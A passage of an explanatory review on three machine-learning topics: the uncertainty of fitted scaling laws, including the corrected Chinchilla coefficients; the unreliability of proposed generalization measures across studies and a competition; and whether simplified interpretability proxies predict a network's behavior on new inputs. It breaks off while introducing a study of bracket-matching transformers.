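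On synthetic data with one input, two settings certified to be within 1% of the lowest possible fitting error still differed 74.6-fold in compute, so better optimization does not always remove the ambiguity. For the real collections, certifying the range of predictions at such tight tolerances exceeded the computing budget, so it is unclear how much of the 14-fold to 146-fold spread would remain at those tolerances.

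### Independent estimates from small networks

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, measured the ambiguity by repeating the whole estimate on fresh samples. They fitted scaling laws to networks with 4 to 34 million parameters and held out networks with up to 268 million. The result depended heavily on how thoroughly they tuned hyperparameters such as the learning rate. They could not estimate a law reliably with 4 or 16 configurations per network size, but with 256 the law predicted the held-out networks accurately, an extrapolation of about one order of magnitude in size.

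They then compared independent estimates, each based on 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The estimated laws agreed well near the data but diverged beyond it, and their values of E varied widely. The samples came from the same kind of network, so these differences are due to sampling error.

As network size N and data set size D grow, A/N^α and B/D^β shrink toward zero and each law's predicted loss approaches its own E, so the gap between two laws' predictions approaches the difference between their values of E. Ranking two models by extrapolating far enough therefore means comparing two estimates of E. Lourie and colleagues consider such estimates unreliable until the measured losses begin to level off.

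### The Chinchilla coefficients

The most widely used estimates of these terms were wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the best balance between network size and data in three ways, the third of which was to fit the parametric formula. They did not release a table of the individual losses, so Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed them from a figure that showed each run as a colored dot. The dot's position gave the run's size and compute, and its color gave the loss to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs, excluded five with very little data per parameter and unusually high losses, and refitted the formula to the other 240.

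| Quantity | Published estimate | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 124.6 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 | 1,293.2 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| a = β/(α + β) | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.02 |

The published E and β are each about four standard errors from their refitted values. The last row gives the exponent a, which describes how the best network size grows with compute. Hoffmann and colleagues reported a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for it. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, while Hoffmann's team probably made fewer than 500. The 80% interval from Besiroglu and colleagues was about 0.05 wide.

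Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author of the Chinchilla study, confirmed the error. The team had averaged the fitting errors over the runs instead of summing them, and with the settings they used, this made the optimizer stop before it had converged. The optimizer also stopped early in the refits to resampled data that produced the confidence intervals, so the parameters barely moved from their starting values and the intervals came out far too narrow.

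Besiroglu and colleagues also found that rounding had made the printed formula fit worse. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Rounding accounted for most of the poor fit, but the unrounded coefficients still fit significantly worse than the new ones.

The next table shows the results of applying the unrounded published coefficients and the refitted ones to two training runs. The first, with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, is inside the range of the original experiments. The second is Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, well outside that range.

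| Part of the loss | 1 billion, published | 1 billion, refit | 70 billion, published | 70 billion, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.693 | 1.817 | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Limited size | 0.360 | 0.357 | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Limited data | 0.477 | 0.356 | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Total | 2.531 | 2.530 | 1.921 | 1.974 |

For the smaller network, the totals agree to within 0.001, although the published data term is a third larger than the refitted one. Errors in the separate terms may therefore not show up in the total. For Chinchilla, limited data accounts for 63% of the loss above the floor with the published coefficients and 48% with the refitted ones. The refit lowers the recommended amount of training data from about 70 tokens per parameter to about 20, the ratio that the original team used for Chinchilla and that its other two methods supported.

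Later work confirmed the correction. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, decoded 115 runs directly from the drawing instructions of another Chinchilla figure, which avoids most of the imprecision of reading colors. They estimated a at about 0.50, with an interval about 0.045 wide. They also reproduced the original narrow interval by starting every refit from the same converged solution.

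Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the original Chinchilla paper allows three different counts of each network's parameters, which differ by up to 15.2%. All three gave similar coefficients and an optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. The terms were less stable when they deliberately added a constant to every count. As the constant went from about −40 million to +40 million, α rose from 0.199 to 0.481 and E from 1.565 to 1.897, and the optimal ratio began to drift with compute. Such errors are realistic, because researchers disagree about whether to count the parameters that convert tokens into vectors.

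The refit's standard error of 0.03 for E is valid only if the formula has the right shape. Videau and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula to their own runs and obtained an E of 1.75, varying by about 0.02 across refits. Adding their coupling exponent lowered it to 1.14, varying by 0.06. On the Farseer runs, the same change lowered E from 0.45 to 0.03. Videau and colleagues do not conclude that the loss has no floor, because none of the runs is large enough for the loss to level off, and a slowly decaying term can take the place of a constant in the fit. The original Chinchilla runs need less coupling, so E may be more stable there.

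The Chinchilla formula is somewhat misspecified for the runs that Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* fitted a separate data curve to these runs for each network size, and most values of the data exponent β fell between 0.3 and 0.6. The formula's single β of 0.37 is therefore a kind of average. A small neural network fitted to the same runs had nearly half the formula's squared error on random splits, which do not test extrapolation.

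### Runs that cannot separate size from data

Many developers train every network on a fixed number of tokens per parameter, so that D = kN. If α and β are equal, the formula then becomes

L = E + (A + B/k^α)/N^α.

The runs determine only the sum A + B/k^α, so any split of that sum between the size and data terms fits equally well. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show that this is a serious problem even when the exponents are only close to equal. With Chinchilla's exponents and a single tokens-per-parameter ratio, they calculate that the confidence interval for A is on the order of 10,000 times as wide as the interval for the sum.

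The test used about 1,900 networks with 5 to 77 million parameters. One design used 12 ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter, and the other was a grid of ten network sizes and 12 amounts of data. Averaged over four formulas and five text collections, the narrow set of ratios had a higher R² than the grid in-sample (0.985 against 0.953) but a lower one on the same held-out runs (0.837 against 0.932). In one pair of Chinchilla fits to networks trained on Wikipedia, the narrow set implied that the best network size grew as compute to the power 0.36, while the grid implied a power of 0.68.

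The advantage may not carry over to other collections of runs. In ten public releases of training runs, two-dimensional subsets beat fixed-ratio subsets of the same size in only about half of the comparisons. But the algebra for a single ratio holds at any scale. Kricheli and colleagues recommend dividing the runs evenly between two widely separated ratios, such as 20 and 400 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla's own runs, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, pass their test for separable terms, but 13 of the 24 published designs they checked fail it.

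### Uses that need the terms and uses that need only the total

A developer who wants to predict the loss of a somewhat larger run under the same recipe needs only the sum of the scaling law's terms, which an extrapolation test can check.

The best division of a compute budget between model size N and data D depends on how fast the loss falls with each. Compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so at the best division, a 1% increase in N lowers the loss by as much as a 1% increase in D. E is a constant and affects neither slope. When Besiroglu and colleagues put the five outlying runs back, B rose from 2,085 to 12,530 and E from 1.82 to 1.89, but the exponent a stayed at 0.51. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* uses a neural network with no separate terms and estimates the same exponent at 0.48.

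The slopes are still uncertain far from the data. Besiroglu and colleagues' fit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for training runs of 10^26 operations or more. On the Farseer runs, Videau and colleagues' formula and Chinchilla's give optimal token-to-parameter ratios that differ about tenfold, only one order of magnitude beyond the data.

Claims about how much each factor contributes to the loss depend on the separate terms of the scaling law. Kricheli and colleagues warn against attributing one percentage of the reducible loss to model size and another to data unless the runs vary the two independently. The loss floor is the term E, and an interval for E from one formula is not enough when another plausible formula changes it by 0.6. A range that covers different formulas and nearly equal fits would be more honest, even if it is wide.

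Comparing architectures can also require knowing E. Normalization layers, which rescale a network's internal activity, come before each main processing step in pre-norm networks and after it in post-norm networks. Lourie and colleagues compared the two by fitting laws to networks with 4 and 34 million parameters and checking them at 134 million. With a separate E for each architecture, the laws predicted that post-norm would overtake pre-norm beyond the tested sizes, but with a shared E they predicted that pre-norm would stay ahead. Both versions predicted the held-out networks about equally well, so the test did not show which was right.

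A shared floor makes sense if E is a property of the text, but these runs cannot confirm that assumption. Lourie and colleagues preferred pre-norm mainly because it did better at the sizes they had measured and was easier to tune.

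## Measures proposed to explain why neural networks generalize

Two networks can both classify every training image correctly and still differ widely in accuracy on new images. The generalization gap is a network's error rate on new data minus its error rate on the training data, so a network that gets no training images wrong and 15% of new images wrong has a gap of 15 percentage points. Theorists have proposed dozens of generalization measures, also called complexity measures, to explain why some networks have larger gaps than others. Each measure is a number computed from the trained network, its training data and the training procedure, without held-out data, and is supposed to rise and fall with the gap.

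Each of these measures is meant to explain the variation in generalization gaps among networks with a single quantity. Researchers usually propose a measure after checking it on a few similar networks, and the relationship may not hold for others. This is a bigger concern than optimism, because most measures have no free parameters fitted to the gaps.

Norm-based measures add up the sizes of a network's weights, on the theory that large weights allow more erratic functions. The simplest is the sum of the squared weights. The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each route from input to output and adds up the products.

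Sharpness measures are based on how easily a change to the weights degrades the network's performance. One version searches for the most damaging direction and measures how far the weights can move in it before the training error reaches 10%. If a small move is enough, the network is "sharp" and is expected to have a large gap between training and held-out error.

PAC-Bayes measures come from a family of theorems that bound the expected error of a network with randomly perturbed weights. One of them is roughly

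‖w‖²/(4s²) + ln((m + 2)/δ),

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, m is the number of training cases, δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails, and s is the standard deviation of the largest random noise the weights can tolerate before the average training error exceeds 10%. A network that tolerates twice as much noise has a first term a quarter as large.

### An average over 2,187 networks

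In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested more than 40 measures on a much larger collection of networks. They chose three values for each of seven hyperparameters (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimizer, weight decay and width) and trained a network for each of the 2,187 (3⁷) combinations on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Counting repeats and a second data set, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), they trained over 10,000 networks. They stopped training each network at the same low training loss, because differences in training loss could otherwise have predicted the generalization gap.

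Each measure was scored by Kendall's rank correlation. For every pair of networks, the measure gets +1 if it puts their generalization gaps in the right order and −1 if it puts them in the wrong order, and the correlation is the average over all pairs. A correlation of 0.5 means that 25% of the pairs are in the wrong order.

The plain correlation can be misleading. Jiang and colleagues considered a measure that ranks networks perfectly by depth but orders networks of equal depth at random. Its correlation in their collection would be 0.362. They therefore also compared networks that differed in only one hyperparameter, computed a correlation for each of the seven hyperparameters, and averaged them. The depth measure's average is 0.11.

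The table gives their results for four of the hyperparameters and the average over all seven. The version of sharpness shown scales each weight's perturbation to that weight's size. The spectral bound is a norm-based measure that multiplies together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input.

| Measure | Dropout | Learning rate | Depth | Width | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
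| Sharpness, scaled | 0.148 | 0.762 | 0.824 | 0.269 | 0.516 |
| PAC-Bayes | −0.076 | 0.705 | 0.546 | −0.086 | 0.360 |
| Path norm | 0.270 | 0.049 | 0.934 | 0.178 | 0.311 |
| Sum of squared weights | −0.516 | 0.174 | 0.330 | −0.170 | 0.052 |
| Spectral bound | −0.762 | −0.665 | −0.908 | −0.240 | −0.434 |

Scaled sharpness does very well on average. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues ranked the networks by their true gaps plus random noise of two percentage points, and that ranking averaged only 0.487. Scaled sharpness does worse on pairs that differ in dropout, putting about 43% of them in the wrong order, compared with 24% on average. The spectral bound should in theory rise with the gap, but it tends to fall as the gap rises.

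### The worst case in place of the average

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objected to this averaging. It argued that a theory that fails badly under some change to the network has not explained generalization, however well it does elsewhere, and that an average can hide the failure. Its re-analysis used new networks and 24 of the measures.

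They defined an environment as a pair of training setups that differ in only one of the following: learning rate, depth, width, number of training examples, or data set (CIFAR-10 or SVHN). One environment might compare networks of depth 2 with networks of depth 3. For each setup they trained ten networks from different random seeds, which gives 100 pairs per environment.

For each pair, they checked whether the measure and the gap changed in the same direction. The sign-error is the share of pairs in which the two did not, with more weight on pairs whose gaps differ more. They discarded pairs whose gaps differed by less than the sampling noise, which Jiang and colleagues had not done. A perfect measure has a sign-error of 0, random guessing 0.5, and a measure that is always wrong 1.

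The robust sign-error is the largest sign-error in any environment, so it can be much higher than the average across environments.

| Environment | Measure A, pairs wrong | Measure B, pairs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Each of nine environments | 5% | 30% |
| The tenth, from four layers to five | 100% | 30% |
| Average | 14.5% | 30% |
| Worst case | 100% | 30% |

Jiang and colleagues' method ranks A above B because A has the higher average rank correlation, 0.71 compared with 0.40. Dziugaite and colleagues' method ranks B higher. An engineer who used A to decide whether to add a fifth layer would get the wrong answer every time, and the average of 0.71 would not reveal this.

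Across more than 1,600,000 pairs of experiments, none of the 24 measures had a lower robust sign-error than a coin flip. Each measure was wrong for all the random seeds in at least one environment.

### What the measures do predict

The results look better when broken down by the type of change. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of adding training examples, which usually shrinks the gap. Many bounds have the form √(c/n), where n is the number of examples, but this does not guarantee that they shrink with more data, because c depends on the trained weights and can grow with n. Some measures based on sums of squared weights did rise with more data, mostly for shallow, narrow networks.

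Norm-based measures did better than the others for changes in learning rate. Changes in depth were much harder, and many measures failed in most of those environments. A PAC-Bayes measure with scaled perturbations did well on the change from depth 3 to depth 4 but failed completely on the change from 4 to 5. Nearly all of its failures were on CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly. On SVHN alone, some measures were fairly reliable in 90% of the environments.

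Varying width was a poor test of the measures because width barely affected the generalization gap. Of the 4,000 environments that varied width, only 328 had differences larger than the noise, and every measure's worst case among those was close to 1.

Even the average results differed somewhat between the two collections of networks. Scaled sharpness had a correlation of 0.824 for changes in depth in Jiang and colleagues' study, but in Dziugaite and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, no measure did much better than chance on average when depth changed. The two studies used different ranges of hyperparameters, and most of the networks in the earlier study used dropout, while none in the later one did. In both studies, the path norm and the PAC-Bayes measures based on noise tolerance did well on average, and the spectral measures did poorly.

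### Is the worst case too strict?

A maximum over thousands of environments depends on only one of them, and adding environments can never lower it. It also can't rank the 24 measures, since all of them had a worst case of 1. For this reason, Dziugaite and colleagues treat it as a starting point and also report the mean and the 90th percentile for each type of change.

Bad luck is not a convincing explanation for the failures, though. A measure unrelated to the gap would rank the 20 networks in an environment at random, and the probability that it would put all ten from one setup on the wrong side of all ten from the other is 1 in 184,756. Luck is more likely where the noise filter removed many of the pairs, but it would still have to explain why all 24 measures failed. When a measure is wrong on every seed, the theory usually leaves out something systematic.

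The more serious objection is that a good explanation may apply only in some cases. Dziugaite and colleagues make this point themselves, using the support vector machine as an example. This classifier separates two classes with a flat boundary, placed as far as possible from the nearest training points. A classical bound on its error is roughly p/n, where p is the number of input dimensions and n is the number of training examples. With 100 dimensions and 10,000 examples, the bound is about 1%, which is enough to explain why the classifier generalizes.

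Suppose the classifier does equally well with 100,000 dimensions. The classical bound is now useless, but another bound depends on the distance between the boundary and the data rather than the number of dimensions. The support vector machine picks the smallest weights that give every training point at least a required score, so a smaller norm corresponds to a larger distance. The norm of the learned weights can therefore replace the distance in the bound, and the resulting bound may track the error closely.

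The norm of a support vector machine's weight vector does not cause its error. The classifier's decisions depend only on the vector's direction, so dividing every weight by ten changes no prediction, but it reduces the norm tenfold and lowers the error bound, which may then be false. A test that included this rescaling would reject the norm as an explanation, although the norm works well for any support vector machine whose weights have not been altered after training.

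Dziugaite and colleagues therefore ask for robustness over a stated family of environments rather than every conceivable one. That seems right, but the result then depends heavily on which family is chosen. Failure under rescaled weights matters little to someone who never rescales them, but failure when depth goes from 4 to 5 is harder to excuse, because developers often change depth and a theory of deep learning should cover such changes.

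### Small changes in training

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found that these measures can fail under even more ordinary changes. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on 100 to 50,000 examples from FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They changed only the optimizer or the learning rate, which barely affected the test error.

With stochastic gradient descent, the path norm started near 10⁵ and fell steadily as the training set grew, as a good measure should. With the Adam optimizer at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and moved up and down. With Adam at a tenth of that learning rate, it was 10⁵ to 10⁶ and fell by four orders of magnitude. In another experiment, some training images had wrong labels, which makes the data harder to learn. The path norm's trend with an increasing share of wrong labels reversed under the same tenfold change in learning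 rate.

The path norm also kept changing after the network reached 100% training accuracy. It declined slowly under stochastic gradient descent and rose about a hundredfold under Adam, but the test error stayed in a similar range. Zhang and Louis suspect that Adam continues to enlarge the network's outputs without changing its decisions much. If so, this is the same problem that arose with the support vector machine. They also prove that for networks whose function does not depend on the scale of their weights, two different schedules of learning rate and weight decay produce the same predictions at every step. Measures that depend on the size of the weights can differ by orders of magnitude between the two runs.

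These results weaken the case for the path norm, which had done well on average in both earlier studies. The PAC-Bayes measure given by the formula above was much less sensitive to the optimizer. However, it took nearly the same values for networks trained on handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, although their error rates clearly differed and fell at different speeds as the training sets grew.

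Zhang and Louis favor a bound based on functions instead of weights. It starts from the probability that a network with random weights fits the whole training set. Simple data are easier to fit by chance, so the probability is higher and the bound is lower. In their experiments, the bound ranked the three data sets correctly, followed the slopes of their error curves, and rose smoothly as they corrupted more labels. It was also fairly close to the actual error, which is unusual. They cite *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) as showing that no bound can be uniformly tight for networks with far more parameters than data.

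Zhang and Louis acknowledge that the bound's stability has a drawback. The bound does not depend on the trained network, so it has the same value whatever optimizer or learning rate the developer used. It therefore cannot explain any effect of those choices, and much of Jiang and colleagues' study was about such effects. The method for computing the bound also leaves out feature learning, the way a network's internal representations adapt to the data. Louis helped develop the bound, so a comparison by other researchers would be useful.

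### A different ranking on medical images

The studies by Jiang, Dziugaite and their colleagues both used small photographs and tens of thousands of training examples. In *Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis*, Vakanski and Xian (2021) tested 25 measures on networks that classify breast tumors in ultrasound images as benign or malignant. They varied only the networks' depth, from two to eight blocks of layers, and trained 20 networks at each depth in each of three experiments.

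The first experiment used 3,574 images and trained the networks until almost no errors remained. The other two used 562 images and ended training when the validation error stopped improving, which is closer to normal practice. In the third, the networks also learned to outline the tumor. The table shows rank correlations with the gap and, for the smaller data set, with the test error.

| Measure | Exp. 1, gap | Exp. 2, gap | Exp. 2, test error | Exp. 3, gap | Exp. 3, test error |
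|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes noise tolerance, scaled | 0.491 | −0.372 | 0.381 | −0.342 | 0.211 |
| Path norm | 0.234 | −0.023 | 0.164 | −0.357 | 0.339 |
| Product of spectral norms | 0.406 | 0.275 | −0.516 | 0.534 | −0.394 |
| Number of parameters | −0.280 | 0.331 | −0.485 | 0.430 | −0.394 |

Vakanski and Xian conclude that the scaled PAC-Bayes measure was the most consistent, as in the photograph studies, but that most spectral measures correlated positively with the gap, unlike in those studies. The first conclusion depends on using test error as the outcome in the second and third experiments. If the gap is the outcome in all three, as it was in the first, the PAC-Bayes measure's correlation changes sign. Only four of the 25 measures then have positive correlations in every experiment, and all four are based on the product of spectral norms, the family that performed badly in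 the photograph studies.

The gap is a strange target in the second experiment because the shallowest networks learned little. They classified 65% of the training images and 62% of the test images correctly, a gap of three points. The deepest networks had a gap of about 15 points but classified 75% of the test images correctly. Vakanski and Xian had a sensible reason to switch to the test error, but they also note that it agrees better with earlier findings, and agreement reached by switching targets is weak confirmation. Since only depth varied, a measure could also score well just by tracking depth, as in Jiang and colleagues' example.

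### A competition with hidden tasks

All of these studies tested existing measures. Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, invited people to invent new ones. Each task was a collection of image classifiers with nearly perfect training accuracy. Entrants could see everything about two public tasks but received only scores on two development tasks. Only their scores on four hidden tasks, which they learned after the competition ended, determined the winner.

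The score was based on how much information a measure adds, beyond some of the hyperparameters, about which of two networks has the larger generalization gap. On the scale that entrants reported, 0 means the measure adds no information and 100 means it fully determines which gap is larger. The score ignores direction, so a measure that always ranks the two networks wrongly scores as well as one that always ranks them correctly. This makes the score a less strict test than the sign-error.

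*Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (Natekar and Sharma, 2020) describes the winning entry and two others from the same team. The winning measure is the product of how loosely a network's internal representations cluster by class and its error rate on blends of two training images from the same class. The other two measure how far altered training images lie from the network's decision boundary, one using blended images and the other using changes such as flips and contrast. The runner-up, described in *Robustness to Augmentations as a Generalization Metric* (Aithal, Kashyap and Subramanyam, 2021), measures how much the network's output changes when its inputs are altered.

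| Entry | Mean score, development tasks | Mean score, hidden tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Winner: clustering × blended-image error | 23.9 | 22.9 |
| Same team: boundary distance, blended images | 38.9 | 13.9 |
| Same team: boundary distance, altered images | 35.0 | 9.3 |
| Runner-up: stability under altered inputs | 41.4 | 10.2 |

The winning entry had the lowest development score of the four. If Natekar and Sharma had been allowed only one entry and had chosen it by development score, they would have submitted the boundary distance with blended images. That entry would still have won, but with a score of 13.9 instead of 22.9.

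Some of the general drop in scores probably reflects harder tasks, since two of the hidden tasks had 37 and 102 classes while the earlier tasks had ten. The change in ranking is more informative, but it depends heavily on one task, a set of flower photographs. The winner scored 44.0 on it, and the team's blended-image boundary measure scored 11.5. Without that task, the winner would average 15.9 and the boundary measure 14.7.

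The third-place team, Lassance, Béthune and colleagues (2020), saw a much steeper fall. They report in *Ranking Deep Learning Generalization using Label Variation in Latent Geometry Graphs* that one of their early measures averaged 32.6 on the public tasks and 0.37 on the development tasks. They could see the generalization gaps on the public tasks while choosing among measures and settings. They then switched to a simpler measure that used blended images. It scored 11.2 on the public tasks and 13.0 on the development tasks, and a version that needed less computation averaged 10.0 on the hidden tasks.

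Such choices can greatly affect a measure's score even when the measure has no fitted weights. Natekar and Sharma's clustering measure scored 1.8 on the public CIFAR-10 task when they computed it at the first layer and 25.2 at the third layer from the end. Picking the layer after seeing the scores amounts to fitting a free parameter.

A later method did better without relying on properties of the network. In *On Predicting Generalization using GANs*, Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) trained an image generator on each task's training set and used each classifier's error on the generated images to predict its gap. Without tuning, this beat the top three teams' entries on four of the six tasks the researchers tried. On two of the four hidden tasks, it scored 30.3 and 33.5, against the winner's 9.2 and 25.9. The researchers left out the other two, including the flowers task, because the generator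 did not suit such small and uneven data sets.

*Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) points out that the generator method does not link the gap to any characteristic of the model. The method substitutes for a test set, and Dziugaite and colleagues had already observed that a test set predicts error accurately but explains almost nothing about it.

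## Whether simplified accounts of a model predict its behavior on new inputs

A generalization measure reduces a network to one number. Interpretability researchers instead try to work out which computations inside a network produce its answers, partly in the hope of predicting what it will do with new inputs. They study the vectors (lists of numbers) that the network computes for each token at each layer. These vectors can have thousands of coordinates, so researchers usually simplify them before interpreting them.

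One common tool is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a sample of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variance, and so on. If two or three directions hold most of the variance, a researcher can plot the vectors along them, look for a pattern and propose a mechanism. Another tool is clustering, which sorts the vectors into a few groups and treats every member of a group as the group's average. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, cautions that much of the interesting information depends on context and that variance alone cannot capture it.

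Researchers can test a simplification by putting the simplified vectors back into the network and running it. The resulting proxy model has only the information that the simplification kept. If the proxy gives the same answers as the original network, the discarded information didn't matter for those inputs, though it may still matter for others.

### Matching brackets with four dimensions

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested proxies on small networks trained on an artificial language made up of 20 types of bracket. Each closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed opening bracket, so ([]) is a valid sentence and ([)] is not. The nesting depth, which is the number of brackets open at a given point, never exceeded 10 in the 200,000 training sentences. The researchers scored the networks on closing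 brackets at least ten positions away from the opening brackets they match.

Each network was a transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer. An attention head computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for each position it can draw information from. It scores each position by multiplying the query and that position's key coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products, then draws most of its information from the positions with the highest scores. In these networks, the queries and keys had 32 coordinates.

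Plots of the leading directions suggested a simple algorithm in which the first layer calculates the depth at each position and the second finds the most recent unmatched bracket at the current depth. Other researchers had written a similar algorithm by hand for the same task.

To check this reading, Friedman and colleagues collected the second layer's keys and queries from 1,000 training sentences. In one simplified version, they used singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA, to keep only the leading directions. In another, they replaced each key and query with the nearest of a few cluster centers. They then compared both versions with the original network on new sentences. Some reused bracket patterns from training with different bracket types, some had new patterns, and some had deeper nesting than the training data. The original network was perfect on familiar patterns, nearly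 perfect on new ones and about 75% accurate on the deeper sentences.

With only four of the 32 dimensions, the proxy made the same prediction as the original network on nearly 100% of the familiar patterns. On new patterns, its predictions differed considerably from the original's, although the original still did well. A proxy based on clustering had the same problem. A researcher who relied on either proxy would have expected the network to fail on sentences that it handled.

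The proxies' errors show that simplification lost information about exact depth. On new patterns, the proxies often attended to a bracket an even number of positions away from the right one. The leading directions clearly encode whether a depth is odd or even but encode the exact depth less faithfully. On the deeper sentences, a proxy with eight dimensions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original model often succeeded.

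However, the familiar patterns were an unusually easy test. The number of possible patterns grows so fast with length that only short ones recur, and the longest sentence in the familiar set had 30 symbols. Friedman and colleagues also drew a random split from the training distribution. Almost all of its sentences had new patterns, and the results were nearly identical to those on long sentences with new patterns. So a random split would have exposed this failure without any distribution shift. Strictly speaking, only the sentences with deeper nesting tested extrapolation.

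### A proxy that beat the original, and a test on computer code

Friedman and colleagues tried a third simplification, called one-hot attention, that did not depend on any sample of data. The second layer's head normally puts almost all its attention on one position, so they made it put all of it there. The simplified model matched the original closely on every test except the one with deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. Its advantage was largest at greater depths and in cases where the original gave its highest score to the correct bracket. The original had lost accuracy by spreading some attention over other positions, which the simplification prevented.

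The one-hot version would therefore have led a researcher to overestimate how well the network handles deep nesting, whereas the low-dimensional version led to an underestimate. No general correction exists, because the direction of the error depends on what the simplification removes.

The same team then trained larger transformers, with four layers of four heads each, to predict the next character in about 200,000 Java functions. They simplified one head at a time and measured how often the simplified model's predictions matched the original's, using only characters that the original had predicted correctly. The match rate was consistently higher on new Java functions than on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go, none of which appeared in training.

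The gap varied a lot with what the network had to predict. It was small for spaces and Java keywords, which a network can often predict from nearby characters, and larger for closing brackets and names that had appeared earlier in the function. Simplifying one head to 16 dimensions lowered agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. That head seemed to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed, which requires picking out one exact position.

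Some shifts in the data did not cause a gap. None was visible on Java functions with deeper nesting than the training data, perhaps because human programmers leave other clues about which bracket comes next. In a further experiment with SCAN, a data set that pairs simple instructions with sequences of commands, there was no gap when a familiar verb appeared in new combinations and a small one when the sequences got longer. All of these networks were small, and the team simplified only one component at a time, so simplifying a whole circuit could cause a larger gap.

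### How a direction with little variance can decide the answer

A hypothetical attention head that encodes bracket depth in two coordinates shows how this can happen. The first coordinate is 10 for odd depths and −10 for even depths. The second is 1 for depths 1 and 2, and −1 for depths 3 and 4. The current position is at depth 1, so its query is (10, 1), and the head should choose the bracket at depth 1. The proxy keeps only the first coordinate.

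| Depth of the bracket | Its key | Score with both coordinates | Score with the first only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 1) | 101 | 100 |
| 2 | (−10, 1) | −99 | −100 |
| 3 | (10, −1) | 99 | 100 |
| 4 | (−10, −1) | −101 | −100 |

If the sample contains only sentences with depths 1 and 2, the second coordinate never changes, so the first coordinate holds 100% of the variance and the proxy always picks the correct bracket. If all four depths are equally common, the first coordinate has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, so the proxy still keeps 100/101, or 99%, of the variance. But it can no longer distinguish depth 1 from depth 3, and its accuracy on that choice falls from 100% to 50%, while explained variance falls by one percentage point. The full head scores the right bracket two points higher than the wrong one, so the right bracket gets about 88% of the attention under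 the usual softmax formula.

PCA measures how much the vectors vary along each direction, regardless of how strongly that direction affects the rest of the network. Refitting on a sample with all four depths therefore wouldn't help if the researcher still kept only the top direction. Friedman and colleagues similarly expect that data with deeper nesting would improve some of their proxies, but they note that a feature that matters for generalization may still account for little variance.

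Networks can represent equally useful features very unequally. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small network trained to report two features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. It learned both perfectly, including on held-out data. In its last internal layer, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%, so a plot of the top components shows only the easy one. This gap arises partly because networks tend to learn simple features first, and it narrowed when the researchers trained the hard feature first. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which first reported these experiments, suggests that such biases might help explain Friedman and colleagues' findings.

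Variance can be an even worse guide in real language models. In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, Quemy (2026) found that two of the 768 directions in the final layer of the smallest GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, hold 90% of the variance. Keeping only 32 directions, which hold 99% of the variance, raised the model's perplexity on held-out text from 29.3 to 269. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. At 29.3, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 29 equally likely tokens.) Small pushes along the eight directions with the most variance changed the model's predictions about a fifth as much as pushes in random directions. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) found a similar effect in GPT-2's middle layers, where keeping only eight dimensions, with about 95% of the variance, raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441.

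This failure is easier to catch than the one in the bracket networks because it appears on ordinary text as soon as someone runs the proxy. It also varies between models. In the final layers of the Pythia and Qwen models that Quemy tested, variance is spread much more widely, and the high-variance directions are roughly the ones the models use. Still, all six models in the study needed 70% to 90% of their dimensions to stay within 5% of their original perplexity.

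### Attention patterns that predicted an unseen rule

Despite these failures, looking inside a network may still help predict its behavior. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings made of one type of bracket. A network could fit the training data by checking either that a string had as many opening as closing brackets or that the brackets nested properly, because every training string satisfied both rules or neither. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the same kind.

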